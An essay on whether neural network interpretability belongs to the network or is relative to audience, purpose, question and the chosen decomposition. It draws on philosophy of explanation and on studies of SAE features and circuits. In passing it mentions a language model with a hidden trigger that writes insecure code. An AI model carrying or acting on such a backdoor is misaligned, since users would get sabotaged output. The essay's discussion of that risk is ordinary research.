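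Erasmus, Brunet and Fisher (2020), in *What is Interpretability?*, argue that the common claim that complex networks are less explainable confuses explanation with understanding. Their example is an 18-layer network that classifies breast density in mammograms. For any classification, one can list the numbers in the image, every weight in the network and the rule that it picks the most probable class. The classification follows deductively from this list, so the list explains it on a standard philosophical account of explanation. With more layers, the list gets longer but the classification still follows from it. They make the same argument for explanations that cite statistical laws, causal processes or mechanisms.

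Added complexity makes the explanation of a network's behaviour harder to understand, but it does not make the behaviour less explainable. How much harder it is to understand depends on the reader, since an engineer may follow an explanation that a radiologist cannot. Philosophers who think that an explanation has to suit its audience would not count a list of the network's weights as an explanation. Erasmus and colleagues reply that people can have an explanation they don't yet understand, as students often do.

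On this account, interpretation means turning an explanation into a more understandable one. An analyst might restrict the explanation to one patient and show which pixels mattered most, or could train a decision tree to imitate the network. A large enough tree can match the network as closely as one likes, but for useful networks the tree tends to become very large, and cutting it down makes it less accurate. Rudin objects to relying on such imitations because one that agrees with the network 90 percent of the time is wrong 10 percent of the time, and one that agreed perfectly would make the network unnecessary.

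This seems to make interpretability a quantity of the explanation rather than the network. The list of weights, the tree and the map of pixels all explain the same network, but they differ in how easy they are to understand. Even two explanations with equivalent content can differ in this way, just as someone may understand a sentence in English but not its translation.

A defender could respond by scoring a network by its best possible explanation, whether or not anyone has found it, so that the score wouldn't change when someone invented a new method. The size of the smallest decision tree that agrees with a network on 99 percent of a fixed set of inputs, for example, is a fact about the network. But the defender has to choose the 99 percent, and that choice can change which of two networks counts as more interpretable. Suppose network A needs a tree with 50 leaves for 90 percent agreement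 and a million for 99 percent, while network B needs 500 for 90 percent and 10,000 for 99 percent. Then A is more interpretable at 90 percent agreement, and B is more interpretable at 99 percent.

The right standard depends on what the explanation is for. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) argues that an explanation may need less detail to support crude interventions on a model than to support guarantees about its performance. It also argues that the best explanation depends on which concepts the reader already has.

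Erasmus and colleagues suggest why simplicity looks like the property underlying interpretability. Calls for explainable medical AI usually have a broad and unspecified audience of clinicians, patients and perhaps the general public. For such a mixed group, simplicity may be the only available proxy for understandability. If so, simplicity seems independent of the audience because nobody has specified the audience.

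### Interpretability as a disposition, like colour

The strongest reply is that a property can belong to an object even if we define it by its effect on observers. On one philosophical account of colour, a tomato is red because it is disposed to look red to normal observers in normal light, so it stays red in the dark and when a colour-blind person looks at it. In 1931 the International Commission on Illumination made this idea practical by defining a standard observer, based on experiments in which people matched colours by mixing red, green and blue light. Laboratories can now calculate the colour of a surface without asking anyone to look at it. Similarly, one could choose a standard context c₀ and define the interpretability of a network, I(M), as its interpretability in that context, I(M; c₀).

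Beisbart gives an account of this kind for opacity, the disposition of a method to resist human knowledge and understanding. He developed it for computer simulations but suggests that it applies to machine learning too. The standard observer is an average scientist who has set up the method and applied it for the first time. A method is opaque to the extent that this scientist finds it difficult to know and understand why its outcomes arise. Understanding includes being able to work out what would have happened if things had been slightly different. In Beisbart's example, a climate simulation predicted a sea-level rise of 0.44 metres between 1990 and 2100. Scientists who fully understood this result could say, without rerunning the simulation, how it would change if the model treated clouds differently.

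*Explaining Epistemic Opacity* (Alvarado, 2021) argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning isn't due to any observer's limitations. If that is right, some obstacles to understanding a network would be the same for everyone. But that wouldn't show that all networks can be ranked in a single order of interpretability.

A standard observer makes the disposition well defined, but someone has to choose the observer. Beisbart says that how "average" is defined makes no practical difference, because simulations are opaque to people on any reasonable definition. This is enough to classify a large network as opaque but not to rank two opaque networks, since a scientist trained in statistics may find one easier to understand and a scientist trained in linguistics the other.

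Colour vision varies as well. According to *Into the Rabbit Hole*, people with apparently normal sight differ surprisingly widely in which colour chip they pick as pure blue, with no green or red in it. Still, most people have the same three types of colour receptor, which gives the standard observer a biological basis. The ability to understand a network depends much more on education and practice, so there is less reason to treat any one group as normal.

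The 1931 colour system describes a colour with three numbers, so even a fixed observer doesn't put all colours in a single order. Similarly, an observer who answers several kinds of question about a network would produce several scores. The defender could rank networks by one of these scores, much as one can rank surfaces by brightness alone. That ranking might be useful, but it would not show that networks keep the same order for other observers and questions.

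### An AI system as the observer

An AI system could make a more convenient standard observer than a person because it can answer thousands of questions and researchers can keep the same version for years. In *Agentic-imodels*, Singh, Tan and colleagues (2026) fit a model to artificial data, print it as text, and give only the text and a question to OpenAI's GPT-4o. The model's score is the share of 200 questions that GPT-4o answers correctly. The questions cover, for example, which variable matters most, what the model predicts for a given case, and which input would produce a given output.

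On the 157 questions that Singh and colleagues held back for the final test, ordinary linear regression scored 0.69 and a small tree 0.66. TabPFN, a neural network for tabular data, predicted best of the 16 standard models but scored only 0.17. AI coding agents then wrote 467 new models, guided by both predictive accuracy and a separate set of questions. One of these models predicted almost as well as TabPFN and scored 0.71. This supports Rudin's claim that, for structured data, a trade-off between interpretability and accuracy is not inevitable.

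The scores agree with human intuition about the clear cases, but they measure a model together with its printed description. In one example, GPT-4o read the equation of a linear model and answered three of four questions correctly. It failed to find the input that would produce a desired output, although the equation contained all the necessary information. Singh and colleagues note that a decision tree makes such answers easier to find, because its endpoints display the predictions. A reader who was better at algebra might find them just as easily from the equation.

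The choice of AI system therefore matters as much as the choice of person. OpenAI released GPT-4o in 2024, and much stronger systems now exist. If researchers replace GPT-4o with a newer system, a model's score may rise even though the model hasn't changed. If they keep GPT-4o, the scores stay comparable but measure what an obsolete system can understand.

*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) uses a different kind of artificial observer, a second network trained to predict the outputs of the network being explained. It measures how much explanations improve those predictions. The two networks have the same architecture, which is reasonable for comparing explanations of one network, but using this method to compare networks with different architectures would also change the observer.

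Interpretability is also less closely tied to simplicity when the observer is an AI. People prefer short rule lists partly because they can keep only a few things in mind. An AI that could accurately follow a decision tree with a million endpoints might handle it as well as one with eight, so two models that differ greatly in interpretability for every human audience could be equally interpretable to the AI. If the AI could also run the network, it could predict any output perfectly without understanding the network. Beisbart considers a similar objection, that scientists can find out what would have happened by running a simulation again. He answers that this often takes a lot of computing time, but leaves open what opacity would mean if the observer were a person and a machine working together.

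## Audience, purpose and question: accounts on which interpretability is relative

Instead of choosing a standard observer, one can accept that a network has no degree of interpretability until someone specifies the observer. The philosopher Paul Humphreys (2009) defined opacity relative to an observer for computer simulations. A system is opaque to an agent at a given time if the agent does not know all of the system's "epistemically relevant elements", roughly the steps and states that the agent could cite to explain what the system does. Zednik (2019), in *Solving the Black Box Problem*, applies this definition to machine learning and concludes that no system is opaque in itself.

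Dependence on an observer refutes the single-quantity view only if it changes how networks rank. One can construct cases where changing only the audience, only the purpose or only the question changes the ranking.

### Audience

People have very different dealings with the same system. Tomsett, Braines and colleagues (2018), in *Interpretable to Whom?*, distinguish six roles, which one person may combine. If a bank uses a network to assess loan applications, the roles look like this:

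| Role | At the bank | What they want to understand |
|---|---|---|
| Creator | The developers | How to improve the system |
| Operator | Staff who deal with customers | What to enter and what to pass on |
| Executor | Senior staff who decide on loans | Whether the output supports a good decision |
| Decision-subject | The applicant | Why the bank refused, and how to challenge or change the result |
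| Data-subject | Earlier applicants whose records trained the network | How their data affects the outputs |
| Examiner | The regulator | Whether the system complies with the law |

These interests can conflict. A lender may not want the system to be very interpretable to applicants, who could then game it. One party may also care about something that nobody else asks about, such as what happens to the model when an earlier applicant's record is deleted. A model that classifies each case by looking up the most similar past cases loses the record at once, but a neural network's weights stay the same until someone retrains it.

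Zhou and Danks (2020), in *Different “Intelligibility” for Different Folks*, sort people by their goals instead of their social roles and find only three main groups. Affectees, such as a person identified by a face recognition system, need to know which changes to the input would have changed the output. Users need to know what the system is for and when it works. Engineers need to know the internal process, because they may have to change it. Knowing how the output depends on the input isn't enough to know the internal process. Someone who knows that a system computes f(x, y) = x² − y² can work out the effect of any change in x or y, but can't tell whether the system subtracts y² from x² or multiplies (x − y) by (x + y). A deep network can therefore be intelligible to affectees, who can learn about it from test queries, while engineers still find it opaque. Zhou and Danks conclude that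 intelligibility is not a property of models in isolation.

Both classifications mix what people know with what they want. A regulator and an applicant differ in knowledge and in aims, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the audience. Zednik notes that people in the same role may also differ in training and background knowledge, but sets this aside. This is the relevant difference here, because it can remain when the purpose and the question are the same.

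*Explanatory pragmatism* (Nyrup and Robinson, 2022) describes an imaginary system that can be adapted to show this. The system predicts traffic jams at a junction from camera images, using a simple rule: the more activity in a certain group of pixels, the likelier a jam. The rule makes immediate sense if the pixels show a road that leads to the junction, but not if they show a car park in another part of the city, although it is equally simple in both cases.

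Suppose two networks have the same size and accuracy, but network A relies on the car park and network B relies on the gaps between cars on the approach road. A taxi driver and a traffic engineer from another city each get a list of each network's most influential inputs and an hour to predict which days each network will fail, so that the city can put extra staff on duty. The driver knows that the car park belongs to a factory and expects A to fail on the factory's holidays, but doesn't know how gaps between cars turn into jams. The engineer knows when gaps predict jams but has never heard of the factory. The driver therefore finds A easier to understand, while the engineer finds B easier.

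One of the main reasons people want interpretability is to predict when a network will fail, and nobody can do that without knowing something about the world. The driver's advantage is therefore relevant to interpretability, though a defender of the single-quantity view could object that it comes from knowing the city rather than the network.

In medicine, an explanation that suits one audience may be useless to another. A review of the debate, *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, quotes the argument that an explanation that assumes a background in computer science may help an auditor but give a doctor almost no information. An explanation simple enough for patients may not help the doctor either.

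### Purpose

Nyrup and Robinson define explainability by what it enables people to do. In a context C, a system is explainable by an explainer S to an audience A to the extent that S can give A the information A needs to draw certain inferences about the system. These are the inferences A needs for the purposes at issue in C. If Mo says he understands his fridge, he may mean that he can keep food fresh in it. If it breaks, the purpose becomes repairing it, and then perhaps only Jill understands it. Nyrup and Robinson let the people discussing explainability set the purposes, even if those people are not the audience. Their reason is that people may disagree about what patients, for example, should be able to do with an explanation, regardless of what the patients want.

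They test the definition on a model by Song and colleagues that predicts whether patients with disorders of consciousness will recover within 12 months. It was right for 88 percent of patients in data from outside the study. Song and colleagues called the model interpretable. It is a linear function of nine inputs, which describe the patient's clinical condition or activity in known brain areas.

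Nyrup and Robinson agree that the model is highly explainable to scientists doing further research, because they can easily compare its weights with the findings of other studies. It is less explainable to a doctor deciding whether to use it at a hospital with different patients. One of its most important inputs is activity in the default mode network, a group of brain areas. Depression, antidepressants, childhood poverty and long practice of meditation can all affect this activity, and neuroscientists do not know whether such differences would invalidate the model's predictions.

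Suppose a patient's blood test points to recovery and the model does not. To weigh the two, the doctor needs to know whether they reflect the same biological process. If they do, agreement between them would add little confidence.

In both cases the doctor lacks knowledge about the brain, not about the model. A discovery in neuroscience could therefore make the model more explainable without anyone changing the model or its description. Of the five obstacles to explainability that Nyrup and Robinson list, only complexity belongs to the model alone. The others are secrecy, an audience without technical training, inputs that do not correspond to familiar concepts, and gaps in knowledge of the domain.

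This case shows that one model can be more explainable for one purpose than for another. For a reversal we need two networks. Suppose the same analysts use the same tool for the same time to predict which of 1,000 loan applications each network will approve. Each network approves 900 and refuses 100, and the analysts do this well:

| | Approvals predicted correctly | Refusals predicted correctly | Total correct |
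|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 890 of 900 | 30 of 100 | 920 |
| Network B | 800 of 900 | 90 of 100 | 890 |

If the analysts want to tell as many applicants as possible what to expect, they understand A better. If they want to find the refusals in advance so that a person can review them, they understand B better, since they would catch 90 refusals instead of 30. They would also send 100 approvals for review, but that may be worth it to catch 60 more refusals. The audience, question, method and time are the same in both cases, but the purpose changes which mistakes matter.

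Nyrup and five colleagues revised the framework in *Explanatory Pragmatism 2.0*, which Aarhus University summarises in *New article by Rune Nyrup* (2026). They now treat explanation as an interaction instead of a transfer of information, and apply this view to input importance scores, interface design and classroom lessons about AI. They argue that the quality of an explanation depends on how well it fits the participants' goals, tools and contexts as well as on technical properties such as faithfulness. If they are right, a researcher who gives people a fixed text and then tests them measures only part of what an explanation can do. Researchers describing the context should also report whether people could ask follow-up questions or try their own inputs.

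### Question

The philosopher Bas van Fraassen argued in the 1970s that an explanation is an answer to a why-question, and that the same words can express different why-questions. On his account a why-question has three parts:

- **The topic** is the fact that someone wants explained.
- **The contrast class** is the set of alternatives. Someone who asks why you closed the window may want to know why you closed it instead of the door, or why you closed it instead of leaving it open.
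- **The relevance relation** determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. Fürnkranz, Kliegr and Paulheim (2019), in *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models*, illustrate this with a patient who has caught a disease. The explanation may concern her medical condition if a doctor is asking, or her habits if she is asking herself.

An answer has the form "P, in contrast to the rest of X, because A", where P is the topic, X is the contrast class and A is the reason. It presupposes that P is true and that the other members of X are false.

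Zednik gives the example of a network that reads handwritten digits. A heatmap marks the pixels most responsible for the output, and in one image the marked pixels look like a 2 and not a 7. The heatmap explains why the network read the digit as a 2 rather than a 7, but it might not explain why the network did not read it as a 3.

Suppose an engineer who wants to correct misreadings gets heatmaps for two networks that read handwritten digits. Network A separates 2s from 7s by the stroke along the bottom, which is obvious from a heatmap, but separates 2s from 3s by pixels scattered over the whole image. Network B separates 2s from 3s by the lower left corner, where a 2 has ink and a 3 usually doesn't, but separates 2s from 7s by scattered pixels. A is easier to understand if the engineer asks "why a 2 rather than a 7?" and B is easier if the question is "why a 2 rather than a 3?", so changing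 one member of the contrast class reverses their order.

Zednik also sorts questions more broadly, following the neuroscientist David Marr. People may ask what a system does, why its behavior is appropriate to its environment, how it produces that behavior, or where in the hardware this happens. At the bank, an employee who enters applications mainly needs to know what the inputs and outputs are, including that dates of birth must be entered with the year first. The senior employee needs to know that an output of 0.794 means a high risk. A regulator asks why the system gives high scores, and in particular whether it associates a foreign place of birth with risk. Developers ask how it combines the inputs, perhaps through internal categories that correspond to something like foolhardiness.

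A good answer to one question about a network, such as what it does, can leave another unanswered, such as why it works. In a well-known and probably apocryphal story, a network learned to tell photographs of friendly tanks from photographs of enemy tanks. Anyone could say that it did this, but it worked only because the friendly tanks had been photographed on a sunny day and the enemy tanks on a cloudy one.

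*The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (Lipton, 2017) similarly compares a linear model with a human decision-maker. The linear model is simple, may be able to give verbal explanations with added techniques, and cannot explain what it depends on in the world. Lipton writes that the answers for the human are "nearly opposite".

### Whether explanations can be relative and still true

In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the best explanation of a neural network depends on the reader's existing concepts and on what the reader wants to do with the explanation. They quote the maxim that "there is no such thing as interpreting a neural network", only interpreting it at a given scale of precision, and add that someone also has to choose how to measure precision. But they deny that any explanation will do as long as it satisfies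 someone, because they hold that whether an explanation is true depends on the network.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's criterion is explanatory faithfulness. An explanation of how a network computes its output implies an internal state at each layer. Researchers can compare these states with the network's actual activations on inputs from a chosen distribution. The closer the match at every layer, the more faithful the explanation. Predicting the right outputs, which they call behavioural faithfulness, is not enough.

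An experiment that Zednik describes shows the difference, although it compares states at successive moments instead of successive layers. In 2018 Hupkes and colleagues studied networks that read expressions such as (5 − ((2 − 3) + 7)) from left to right and work out the result. There are at least two ways to do this:

- **Inner brackets first:** 2 − 3 = −1, then −1 + 7 = 6, then 5 − 6 = −1.
- **A running total, with signs flipped where the brackets require it:** 5 − 2 = 3, then 3 + 3 = 6, then 6 − 7 = −1.

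Both give −1. But just after reading the 3, a network that uses the first method should have an intermediate result of −1, and one that uses the second should have 6. Hupkes and colleagues trained further networks to read the intermediate result from the internal activity, and what they found fitted the running total better. An explanation in terms of inner brackets would predict every correct answer and still get the steps wrong. (Reading a value from the activity shows that the information is there, but researchers have to change the activity to find out whether the network uses it.)

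An engineer and a regulator may need different explanations of the same network, and both explanations may be true. This plausibly reconciles relativity with truth, but faithfulness is still partly relative. An explanation may match the activations on ordinary prompts and fail on prompts that give the year as 2024, so the result depends on D. It also depends on how close a match researchers decide they need. Faithfulness also cannot serve as the single quantity I(M), because it measures how well an explanation fits a network. A complete list of a network's weights and operations always fits it perfectly, but people cannot use that list.

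Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider the possibility that networks use concepts people do not have. People could learn some of these, but others, which they call alien, might be impossible to translate. If one network relied mostly on alien concepts and another relied on them very little, the first might be harder to understand for every human audience and most purposes. Ayonrinde and Jaburi state the conjecture that people can understand most of what matters in such networks, but they leave the arguments for and against it to later work.

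Morreale, Serrà and Mitsufuji (2026) suggest, more radically, that explanations may emerge from the interaction of the model with its interpreters, data, tools and social setting, rather than reside in the model. This may describe how people arrive at explanations, but it makes it harder to say what is wrong with the explanation in terms of inner brackets. The simplest answer is that the network doesn't work that way, regardless of who asks for the explanation.

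### Whether to give up the term

If interpretability depends on so much, researchers might do better without the word, and Krishnan argues for something close to this in *Against Interpretability* (2020). On Krishnan's account, "interpretability" and related terms lack precise meanings when applied to algorithms, and without an adequate account of the concept nobody can judge whether a technical property such as sparsity captures it. People also usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as justifying decisions or avoiding discrimination, which they may be able to achieve without interpreting anything. A bank can look for discrimination, for example, by comparing the network's errors across groups of applicants. Krishnan argues that people who call the problem a lack of interpretability mistake one possible solution for the problem and overlook others, and recommends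 that they talk about their aims where they can.

The case of a tool for detecting sepsis supports this advice. According to Nyrup and Robinson, the clinicians who used it did not care about interpreting the cause of the sepsis, since the treatment would be the same. They wanted to know what data the tool used, how its developers had validated it and which decisions it was meant to support. The developers also built trust by involving clinicians in the work. Grote takes a related but milder position in *The Allure of Simplicity*, that opacity in medical models is a problem insofar as it threatens efforts to ensure that a model works for new patients or to help clinicians and machines make good decisions together.

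Krishnan is right that people have not agreed on what interpretability means. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) still found no explicit agreement on the foundations of explanation in medical AI. Erasmus and colleagues reply that this does not make defining the term pointless, and they attempt a definition in their own account of interpretation. Nyrup and Robinson also keep the vocabulary. Researchers, doctors and regulators have to talk to each other, and a shared definition that requires them to specify audience and purpose lets them see whether they disagree about a model or about what it is for.

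Krishnan's advice depends on people being able to test for what they want. They can test for differences in error rates between groups. But the developers of a language model with a hidden trigger may not know which inputs to try, and Doshi-Velez and Kim argued that people want interpretability largely because they cannot write down everything they want from a system. In such cases, people may have to study the network's internal workings. Even then, "find out what makes the model write insecure code" is a much clearer goal than "make the model interpretable".

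### Whether relativity makes interpretability subjective or unmeasurable

Interpretability can depend on context without being a matter of opinion, just as solubility depends on temperature. At 20°C, 100 grams of water dissolve about 36 grams of table salt and about 32 grams of potassium nitrate, but at 60°C they dissolve about 37 grams of salt and about 110 grams of potassium nitrate, so which substance is more soluble depends on the temperature. Similarly, once the context is fixed, how many questions people answer correctly about a network is a matter of fact, and they may be mistaken about how well they did. Zhou and Danks likewise ask what understanding people need for their goals, regardless of whether a system seems intelligible to them.

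The choice of purpose is less objective, and critics worry that an odd enough purpose could make anything a good explanation. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI), the goodness criteria and the grasp-ability test* (2018) asks why one shouldn't hypnotise doctors if the aim is simply to make more of them trust an AI's diagnoses. Nyrup and Robinson discuss relatives who ask why an AI system predicts that a patient will not wake from a coma. Nyrup and Robinson accept that the positions of the stars would be a good explanation if the relatives believe in astrology and the only purpose is to help them tell a coherent story about the illness.

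They reply that people usually want the story to be true as well. If someone proposed telling the relatives a comforting falsehood, the disagreement would be about ethics, and they think it better to argue about that openly than to hide it in the definition of explanation. This is a reasonable answer for conversations with patients. When the aim is to understand a network, it is simpler to require faithfulness from the start, which rules out the stars as an explanation because the system does not use them.

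Interpretability can be measured even if it is relative. Tomsett and colleagues define it relative to an agent and think their definitions point towards something quantifiable. Fürnkranz and colleagues define one model as more comprehensible than another, with respect to a task, if a person makes fewer mistakes when applying it to new cases. They also describe Dhurandhar and colleagues' proposal that a model is δ-interpretable relative to a person or another model if information from it improves that person's or model's performance by a factor of δ. If explanations of a network cut a trainee's error rate from 20 to 10 percent and a specialist's from 5 to 4 percent, they reduce errors by a factor of 2 for the trainee and 1.25 for the specialist. Neither factor measures the network's interpretability for people in general.

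The relational view allows interpretability to be a quantity, as solubility is. It holds that a complete statement of how interpretable a network is must also specify the audience, purpose and question, just as a complete statement about solubility specifies the solvent and the temperature. Chemists often leave these out when everyone assumes water at room temperature, and researchers who share an audience, purpose and question could talk about "more interpretable" networks in the same way.

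An important difference between solubility and interpretability is that chemists have measured how solubility changes with temperature. They can use a published curve to predict which substance will dissolve better at 60°C. Nobody has a comparable curve for interpretability, so a researcher who finds that engineers understand network A better than network B has no established way to work out whether doctors would too.

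### How often the order changes

The invented traffic, loan and digit examples show only that rankings of networks can reverse. Tomsett and colleagues, Zhou and Danks, Zednik, and Nyrup and Robinson argue from scenarios and cases, not from scores for the same networks in several contexts. Their arguments make it plausible that people in different roles need different things. But the network that serves one need best might usually serve the others best too, so rankings might not reverse often.

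Fürnkranz and colleagues studied rules rather than networks, collecting almost 3,000 judgments from 390 people about rules that a program had learned in four domains. The participants showed no strong preference for shorter rules, which are often assumed to be more interpretable, and in two of the domains they tended slightly to prefer longer ones. However, they were judging which rule was more convincing, not how well they understood it. Fürnkranz and colleagues give the example of a rule that always predicts the most common outcome, which everyone can understand but hardly anyone would find convincing.

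The experiment by Szablewski and colleagues with small language models is more direct evidence, since the rankings did not carry over reliably from one explanation method to another. But it varied the explanation method and the behaviour to be discovered, not the audience or purpose.

To find out how much the audience matters, researchers would have to test different audiences, say doctors and engineers, on the same networks and keep everything else the same. With ten networks, they could count how many of the 45 pairs change order between the doctors' ranking and the engineers' ranking, and compare this with the number that change order between two groups of engineers. If the counts were 9 and 8, the profession would hardly matter, and most of the reversals would be noise. If they were 20 and 3, a ranking for engineers would be a poor guide for doctors. The same design would work for purposes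 and questions.

The result would also depend on which networks the researchers chose. Every human audience would probably rank two networks of enormously different sizes in the same order, but small differences in what people knew or wanted could reverse the order of many more pairs when the networks were about the same size. Near-perfect agreement on a sample of very different networks would therefore be no reason to expect the same agreement on similar ones.

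## Whether interpretability belongs to the network or to the analyst's decomposition

Even when researchers agree on the audience, purpose and question, they usually have to choose how to divide a network into parts before they can measure its interpretability. Most measurements score the parts of a large network rather than the whole, for example by counting the neurons that respond to a single concept, or by testing how well short labels predict when SAE features are active. The score therefore depends on the chosen parts as well as the network. Researchers at Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the first step in understanding a network is to identify the correct components to analyse. If every network has one correct set of components, a score based on any other set is a mistake, and interpretability could still be a property of the network alone. But if several sets are equally good, two careful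 researchers could give the same network different scores.

### Two concepts and a rotation

Suppose two neurons encode whether a text is in French and whether it is about law. For simplicity, these neurons output their weighted sums unchanged, so their activations can be negative. If the text is in French, both activations increase by 1. If it is about law, the first decreases by 1 and the second increases by 1.

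| Text | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | New axis 1 | New axis 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English novel | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| French novel | 1 | 1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| English contract | −1 | 1 | 0 | 1.41 |
| French contract | 0 | 2 | 1.41 | 1.41 |

Neuron by neuron, the network looks mixed. Neuron 2 is equally active for a French novel and an English contract, and neuron 1 is at zero for both a French contract and an English novel. But on a plot with one neuron on each axis, French lies along one diagonal and law along the other. If an analyst turns the axes by 45 degrees, each new axis tracks one concept:

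u₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2, u₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2

For the same network, the share of parts with a single meaning is 0 percent if the parts are neurons and 100 percent if they are the new axes.

An engineer could also build a second network whose neurons are the new axes. The next layer receives only weighted sums of the activations, Wh. If R is the rotation, so that u = Rh, then Wh = (WRᵀ)u, because Rᵀ undoes R. If the engineer rotates the weights that feed the two neurons and replaces W with WRᵀ, the new network gives the same output as the old one for every input. A score based on individual neurons would still be 0 percent for one network and 100 percent for the other.

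This works because the two neurons are linear. If they also applied the usual fixed function, replacing negative values with zero, the English contract would produce (0, 1) instead of (−1, 1) in the first network but still (0, 1.41) in the second, so the two networks would no longer be equivalent. This is some reason to consider neurons the network's own parts. But the layers of a language model pass information through the residual stream, a running total that each layer reads and adds to, and no such function acts on its dimensions one at a time.

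### How much the features depend on the SAE

Researchers train SAEs to automatically find directions like the new axes. If a network had one correct set of features and SAEs found it, two SAEs trained on the same activity should learn the same features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this on one layer of Pythia 160M, a small language model. They trained two SAEs with about 33,000 features each on the same text in the same order, varying only the random starting weights.

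An algorithm then paired the features of one SAE one-to-one with those of the other to maximize the average similarity. Each feature has one direction for detecting it in the network's activity and another that the SAE adds to its reconstruction of that activity. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if both directions led to the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, and two random directions in a space with hundreds of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular.

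By this standard, the two SAEs shared 42 percent of their features. In a larger model, Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features per SAE, the figure was 30 percent. When Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs on the Pythia layer, about 35 percent of the features in a typical SAE had no match in any of the other eight. Some unmatched features were easy to interpret, such as one that was active on abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations. Its closest available partner was active on fragments of longer words.

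SAEs trained with the penalty λ Σ|zᵢ| agreed with each other more than SAEs of a newer type that keeps a fixed number of features active. Earlier studies of GPT-2 with smaller dictionaries had found that SAEs shared more than 90 percent of their features. Agreement also increased with longer training but decreased with larger dictionaries.

The features that differ may also matter less than the percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a newly trained SAE. The stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct the activity and preserve the network's predictions. Each unstable feature had little effect by itself, but these features reflected small groups of dimensions that recurred across SAEs. Similarly, if two analysts in the French and law example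 found the same plane but drew different axes on it, the plane would be a fact about the network even if the axes were not.

Changing the size of the dictionary changes the features too. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (made of units that can't be split further). They trained eight SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 Small, with between 768 and 98,304 features, and inserted features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of the added features improved the reconstruction, which showed that the smaller dictionaries were missing information and were therefore incomplete. The SAE with 1,536 features, for example, had 657 unlike anything in the smallest one, including a feature for the phrase "make sure".

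In larger dictionaries, many features are not atomic. Leask and colleagues trained another SAE to describe the 49,152 features of one dictionary as combinations of 2,304 simpler ones. It split a feature for Albert Einstein into features for science, famous people, astronomy, German, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. (The split was only approximate. Overall, the simpler features accounted for 55 percent of the variance.)

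Leask and colleagues use colours and shapes to explain why SAEs learn such compounds. Suppose a network represents three colours and three shapes, each with its own perpendicular direction. A dictionary of six features describes a blue square with two features of strength 1, for a penalty of 2λ. A dictionary with a feature for each of the nine combinations uses one feature. The blue and square directions add up to a vector of length √2, and SAE features normally have length 1, so this feature has strength √2 and the penalty is about 1.41λ. Both dictionaries reconstruct the blue square perfectly, so training favours the nine compounds if there is room for them, although the six features are more basic.

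Leask and colleagues advise researchers to choose a dictionary size that suits their task. They are unsure whether canonical units exist. Their results are evidence against using SAEs to find such units, but another method might still find them.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

A defender of the single-quantity view could therefore blame the SAEs. This defence is weaker when researchers can check the possible explanations one by one. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for a tiny network with two hidden layers of three neurons. The network computed XOR, a logical function that is 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is "x or y, but not both", and another is "x without y, or y without x".

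Méloux and colleagues searched every sub-network and found 85 that computed XOR perfectly on their own. For each one, they found an average of 536 ways to read the neurons as logic gates that fitted the activations. They also started from two candidate algorithms and searched for places in the network that behaved like the algorithms' intermediate steps, even when they intervened on the activations. Both algorithms passed this test perfectly, and there were 159 ways to locate them in the network.

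As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations per network rose from 38 to about 910,000, and no network had exactly one. Preferring the sparsest explanation did not narrow them to one. However, networks trained to compute several logical functions at once had fewer explanations, so a network that has to use its neurons efficiently may have fewer possible explanations.

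These are toy networks, and nobody can list all the circuits in a language model. Méloux and colleagues did find 3,209 circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that distinguishes handwritten 0s from 1s. They point out that an analyst who only wants to predict or control a network may not need a unique explanation. Physicists, for example, use two formulations of classical mechanics that posit different entities and make the same predictions. But anyone who scores a network by the size or simplicity of its circuit has to specify which circuit they are measuring.

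Circuits may also disagree because of the network itself. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) found that circuits for different variants of the same task can share few connections, and that a circuit found with one variant can reproduce the model's behaviour poorly on another. Its explanation is that a model may use different mechanisms for examples that people put under one label. If so, the analyst was wrong to look for a single circuit.

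### Interpretable features in random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested whether SAE scores depend on what a network has learned. They trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. A language model labelled 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge which highlighted words had activated the feature. In many settings, the random networks scored about as well as the trained ones, and the gap was smaller for the larger models. Scores were near chance only in a control that gave a token new random numbers every time it appeared.

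Random networks can have features that are easy to label because text is already orderly. For example, Heap and colleagues found a feature for the word "tasks" in a randomised version of the largest model. The word normally enters the network as the same list of numbers each time, and fixed random weights transform similar inputs in similar ways.

In the later layers, features of the trained networks responded to a wider range of tokens, while those of the random networks still responded to only one or a few. The SAEs had therefore captured something that training added, but the usual scores did not reflect it. Such scores are noisy and can be high because of regularities in the text, so a researcher who compares trained networks should also report the scores of random networks of the same sizes.

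### The 2026 case for neurons

Analysts who study neurons don't have to train a second network to find them. Many researchers had moved away from neurons because of examples like the one in the image network InceptionV1 that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped produce some of this evidence, but argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026) that the field had misread it.

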